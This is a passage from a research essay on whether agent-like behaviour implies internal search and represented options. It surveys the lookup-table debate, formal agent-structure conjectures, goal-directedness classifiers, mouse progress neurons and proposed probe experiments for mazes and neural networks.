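Nobody seems to have run the whole test. Ballesta and colleagues used a weak current to change the value of an offer and the monkey's choice, but electrical stimulation is too crude to show that everything else stayed the same. Berg changed a value that did not appear in the text, but both zones were plainly on offer, and he imposed the values instead of decoding them. Steering the Sokoban network can change the player's route, but the network has no separate value to raise.

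The simple model-free agent with one number for each lever would also pass the test, so passing would not show that a network foresees anything. Researchers would need to add an outcome devaluation test to find out whether the decoded values depend on what the actions lead to.

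## Goal-directed behaviour without represented options

A network might reliably reach its goal even if a careful search finds no options represented in its activations. A thermostat controls temperature without representing options, and a chess program can win by looking up moves in a stored table. Whether a system could do this across a wide range of situations is an open question. LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* frames it as whether systems that behave like agents must have an internal structure that makes them agents.

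### The giant lookup table

Scott Garrabrant asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. One architecture he had in mind has a world model and a goal, and searches for an output that the model predicts will lead to the goal. He warned that the question was not well specified, and hoped that trying to answer it would help define its terms. Defining agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce would make the answer trivially "yes".

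The obvious counterexample is a giant lookup table, which lists an action for every possible history of observations. Such a table could behave exactly like an agent without containing a model, a goal or a search. Garrabrant replied that the table may not refute his conjecture, because filling in the right entries might require an agent-like architecture. A simple program could print every possible table, including the agent-like ones, but somebody would then have to pick out an agent-like one. The conjecture therefore allows the agent-like architecture to be in the program itself, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to our attention.

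A commenter gave the example of the *Sphex* wasp, which responds to the same stimulus in the same way every time. The wasp may not search for anything, but evolution selected among many variants of its ancestors. Garrabrant was inclined to count evolution as agent-like. The commenter noted that counting evolution makes the conjecture easier to prove but less informative. If any process that provides information about outcomes counts as a search, and anything correlated with the environment counts as a world model, the conjecture is almost bound to be true.

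Training is the obvious part of a neural network's causal history to examine, because it may have compared possible actions and left only the most successful ones for a probe to find.

### From a question to a theorem

In 2022 John Wentworth described a more demanding version, the conjecture that a system very probably contains a world model and a search process if it robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small range of their possible states. The word "robustly" excludes some apparent counterexamples that commenters suggested, such as a virus that makes a whole population cough and a script that takes over computers through a security flaw. Neither plans anything, but the virus fails once immune systems adapt, unless it evolves, and the script fails once somebody fixes the flaw.

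Wentworth wanted a result about internal structure, so he would give no credit for showing only that a system *behaves* as if it had a model. He used "search" to mean a separable part of the system that takes in a problem or goal and returns a plan. However, this part need not list the possible actions and work out what each would lead to, so a probe for a list of options might find nothing even if somebody proved the result he wanted.

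One of his readers described an algorithm that would be even harder to interpret. It starts with a plan and repeatedly improves it against sampled models of the world, without storing an overall picture of the world. Someone who had only the machine code would struggle to separate the modelling from the planning. The algorithm also does not need to store a list of alternatives, since it can make small changes to a single plan.

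Alex Altair tried to make the problem precise in 2024. In his scheme, many policies each run in many environments. He discards policies whose performance after t steps falls short of the ideal by more than δ, and policies that take more than n bits to describe. The limit on length is there to exclude lookup tables. If a policy receives one bit of information at each step, a table needs about a million rows to cover every history of 20 steps, and about 10³⁰ rows for 100 steps. Altair hoped to show that every remaining policy π satisfies

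struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n)

Here struct(π) is the degree of agent structure in the policy π, perhaps 0 for a lookup table and 1 for an ideal agent. The allowance ε should shrink towards 0 as the policies run longer and the performance standard gets stricter.

The environments must also be varied enough. Altair gives mazes without loops as an example of a set that is too simple, because a policy that always keeps to the left-hand wall will reach the end. This policy has to detect whether the way left is open, but if so, it can ignore every other direction. A probe for the other open corridors could therefore fail even though the policy solves every maze. In mazes with loops, the same policy might circle forever.

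Altair's work identified the pieces a theorem would need but left the most important ones undefined, including struct itself. He said it was not yet even a conjecture, and *Agent structure problem*, a page from his research group Dovetail, calls it "pre-formal". According to Dovetail, a proof would let researchers infer from a system's performance how agent-like it must be inside. A disproof would show that some systems can perform reliably in many environments without being agents, which Dovetail thinks would make them less dangerous. That conclusion seems hasty, because a table filled in by a dangerous planner would take the same dangerous actions in every situation it covered.

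Some theorems now exist for narrower questions. Richens and colleagues proved one about agents with many goals, but *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that such theorems recover the world model by querying the agent rather than by finding it inside the agent. Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) gets closer to internal structure. It proves that agents that do well on average over a suitable range of prediction tasks must have memories that distinguish between histories when the difference matters to those tasks.

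The proof again uses bets. Suppose that action L would succeed with probability 0.8 and action R with probability 0.2. An agent's *regret* is the share of the best possible success rate that it loses. If it picks R a fraction w of the time, its regret is

1 − [(1 − w) × 0.8 + w × 0.2] / 0.8 = 0.75 × w

An agent with a regret of at most 0.1 can pick R no more than 13% of the time, so it must somehow distinguish this situation from one in which R is the better choice. But if the two probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48, the regret is only about 0.08 × w, so the agent could make the worse choice every time and still have a regret below 0.1.

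Nayebi concludes that no such theorem can show that an agent must draw distinctions that its tasks never test. His theorems also concern predictions about the outcomes of actions, and don't require the agent to store a list of the actions.

### Telling optimised policies from random ones

If the search took place in a table's causal history, it may have left traces in the entries. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, trained classifiers that can detect such traces, although they describe them as measuring goal-directedness. They produced training examples in three ways:

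- *Random policies*: pick an action at random for each state.
- *Dense-reward policies*: give every state or transition a random reward, then find a policy that is nearly the best for those rewards.
- *Sparse-reward policies*: do the same, but give almost no reward except at a few states or transitions.

They expected the sparse-reward policies to be the most goal-directed, because collecting rare rewards requires looking further ahead. To score a policy, they choose two of these methods and train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from each. If p is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a policy came from the more goal-directed method, its score is

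G = p / (1 − p)

A policy with p = 0.8 scores 4, which means the more goal-directed method is four times as likely as the other to produce it.

In the simplest experiment, Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 small environments, each with ten states and four actions, one of which left the state unchanged. Each policy was a lookup table with one action per state, and half of the tables were produced by optimisation. The most useful clue to whether a policy had been optimised was how often it stayed in the same state. Optimised policies did so less often, and they tended to visit states from which they could reach many others. A lookup table can therefore keep many options open in the environment without representing any of them. The classifiers failed to distinguish sparse-reward from dense-reward policies in these environments.

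The classifiers did separate the two in a game where a taxi collects and delivers passengers. But when Xu and Rivera altered 70 to 80 of the 500 actions in policies trained on the game's real reward, so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the ratings barely changed. The classifiers seemed to be responding to how often the taxi stood still. *Measuring coherence and goal directedness in RL policies*, an earlier account of the project, was more optimistic about the taxi results, although it reported that ratings began to fall for taxis trained for more than 10,000 episodes. In the later paper, Xu and Rivera call the taxi tests inconclusive.

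Only their last experiment used a network's activations. They fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B on worked maths problems. For some copies the loss covered every token, and for others only one or ten random tokens in each text, as an analogue of sparse reward. A classifier trained on the activations of copies fine-tuned on one set of problems also worked on copies fine-tuned on another. It rated the one-token copies as the most "sparse", then the ten-token copies, then the copies trained on every token.

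This shows that the type of training leaves a trace in the activations, but it's unclear why the trace should be goal-directedness. All the copies learned to predict the next token of somebody else's solution. The one-token copies also learned from far fewer tokens per text, so the classifier may have detected how much the extra training changed the model. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that the classifier may be picking up quirks of the fine-tuning process.

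### One goal, many inner designs

Rajcic and Søgaard criticise this work as part of their argument that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They point out that different systems can pursue the same goal by different means, which philosophers call *multiple realizability*. One mouse might find cheese by following its smell and another by remembering a route, and a single mouse might use both methods at different times. A probe that detects one method could miss the other.

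They also argue that the environment partly determines what a system's goal is. Suppose a mouse learns to find cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. It may be directed towards cheese even though it has no representation of cheese for a probe to detect.

To support the first argument, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small classifiers, each on one of two tasks. In both tasks, the classifier sorted points into two groups that a straight boundary could separate, but the points came from different distributions. Rajcic and Søgaard then trained linear and non-linear probes to tell from a classifier's weights which task it had learned. With enough classifiers to give reliable results, both kinds of probe did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly.

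The experiment is a poor guide to what probes of activations can find. Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their weights, doesn't change a network's outputs, and ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Two separately trained networks may therefore do the same thing with weights that look unrelated. A probe of activations normally avoids this problem because it works within one network, where each unit keeps its place from one input to the next.

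Even across networks, a probe may not always fail. A linear classifier with no hidden layer has weights that point across the boundary between its two groups. If one task separates left from right and the other separates top from bottom, a simple probe should be able to tell them apart. The weights also contain information about the task in some form, since they determine every answer the classifier gives. Running each classifier on a few points where the tasks call for different answers would show which task it had learned.

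These classifiers also don't act. They sort points into groups, and their outputs don't affect their next inputs. Their tasks are "goals" only in a loose sense, and the experiment can't show whether probes would find options in a system that has them.

The argument from multiple realizability does not depend on the experiment. A probe trained on one network may not work on another, and a probe trained on one kind of maze may not work on mazes where the same network uses a different method. Five Sokoban networks did have similar path channels, but they all shared the same design.

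The argument about the environment still holds too, and it applies to options as well as goals, as Schwarz's berry example illustrates. Researchers can sometimes test which description fits the system, for example by offering the mouse white cheese and yellow soap.

Neither argument shows that measuring goal-directedness is hopeless, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures may be useful heuristics if researchers are open about their assumptions. They would rather study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations with several agents. These simulations could reveal dangerous behaviour without anyone defining a goal. But as with other behavioural tests, researchers could not use them to distinguish a system that searches through options from one that looks up its actions in a table.

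### Progress instead of options

Rajcic and Søgaard also cite an experiment on mice as evidence that an animal can reach a goal without representing it explicitly. In *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure* (2024), El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues trained 13 mice to visit four places in a small maze in a fixed order. The mice got a drop of water at each place, and after the fourth they had to return to the first. The four places changed from task to task, but the mice always had to visit them in a repeating loop. Experienced mice learned this structure. On their first trial of a new task, they took the shortest route from the fourth place to the first more often than chance, although they had not yet needed to make that journey in the new task.

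The researchers recorded neurons in the medial frontal cortex of seven of the mice and found that 74% were tuned to the animal's progress towards its next reward. One neuron might fire early in each journey and another just before the end, wherever the reward was. The pattern stretched or shrank to fit the length of the journey, and neither speed, elapsed time nor distance could explain it.

Other results from the same experiment suggest that mice represent more than progress. Some neurons fired at a fixed stage of the task after the mouse had been at a particular place. For example, a neuron might fire one and a half rewards after the mouse had passed through the top middle square, whatever it had done since. How strongly these neurons fired predicted, sometimes tens of seconds ahead, whether the mouse would return to that place, even after the researchers controlled for its choices on the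 previous ten trials. El-Gaby and colleagues propose that these neurons together encode the whole sequence of upcoming steps. Such a sequence is close to a represented plan, but it leaves out the other steps the mouse could take.

Progress is still a useful target for probes, because a system can track it without comparing any options. Researchers could label each moment in a maze with

progress = steps taken since the last goal / total steps from that goal to the next

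An agent two steps into a four-step route and an agent five steps into a ten-step route would both have the label 0.5. Routes of very different lengths would prevent a probe from succeeding from the step count alone. A baseline probe of the raw input would show how well the label can be predicted from the visible distance to the goal.

A progress signal alone wouldn't establish goal-directedness either. A music player tracks how much of a song is left without trying to reach the end. Researchers could test what the signal tracks by blocking the route halfway and forcing a long detour. The signal should fall when the agent discovers the obstacle if it tracks progress towards the goal, but keep rising or stop if it tracks progress through a stored sequence of moves.

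### Three explanations for a failed probe

Suppose an agent with memory turns left at a junction, and the probes find no sign that it represents the open corridor leading down. The network may not represent the available options, it may represent them in a form the probes miss, or the agent may not need to represent them for this task.

To argue that the options are absent, researchers must show that their probe would probably have found them. They could train a second network of the same design to report the available moves as well as to navigate, then apply the same kind of probe to an earlier layer. The second network must contain the information somewhere, so if the probe fails there too, its failure on the original network is weak evidence of absence. If it succeeds, absence becomes more plausible in the original network, though that network could store its options differently. Even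 then, absence is evidence against goal-directedness only on accounts that require this kind of inner structure, and Kenton and colleagues' account does not require it.

Behaviour can reveal options that a probe has missed. Researchers could show the agent the junction, with the corridor leading down open in half of the trials and closed in the rest, then hide the maze and close the corridor on the left. If the agent tries to go down more often when the downward corridor was open, it must have stored something about that corridor. To find where it is stored, researchers could copy activations from a run with the downward corridor open into a run with it closed, one layer at a time, until the agent starts trying to go down. This works whether the network stores the information linearly or non-linearly, but it may fail if several layers hold copies.

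A probe at a single token may also miss options that a language model represents one after another. *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, a March 2026 post, describes language models as lookup tables of short computations rather than stored actions. Some commenters accepted much of this picture but objected that many such computations in sequence can add up to reasoning. One pointed out that a model can also directly use activations from earlier tokens, so it can pass on more information than the text contains.

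An agent could fail the hidden-maze test because it did not need to remember the other corridor. A policy that follows the left-hand wall doesn't use that information, and Li, Cao and Cheung's analysis shows that a system can act perfectly while keeping only its best action. Researchers can test this explanation by leaving the weights unchanged and giving the agent a task that requires it to compare routes, such as a junction where either corridor may be shorter. If probes then find both corridors in its activations, the network can represent its options and probably didn't need to in the original maze. If probes find both only after further training, that training probably created the representations. If the agent chooses well between the corridors but probes still don't find them, the probes are probably failing to detect representations that are there.
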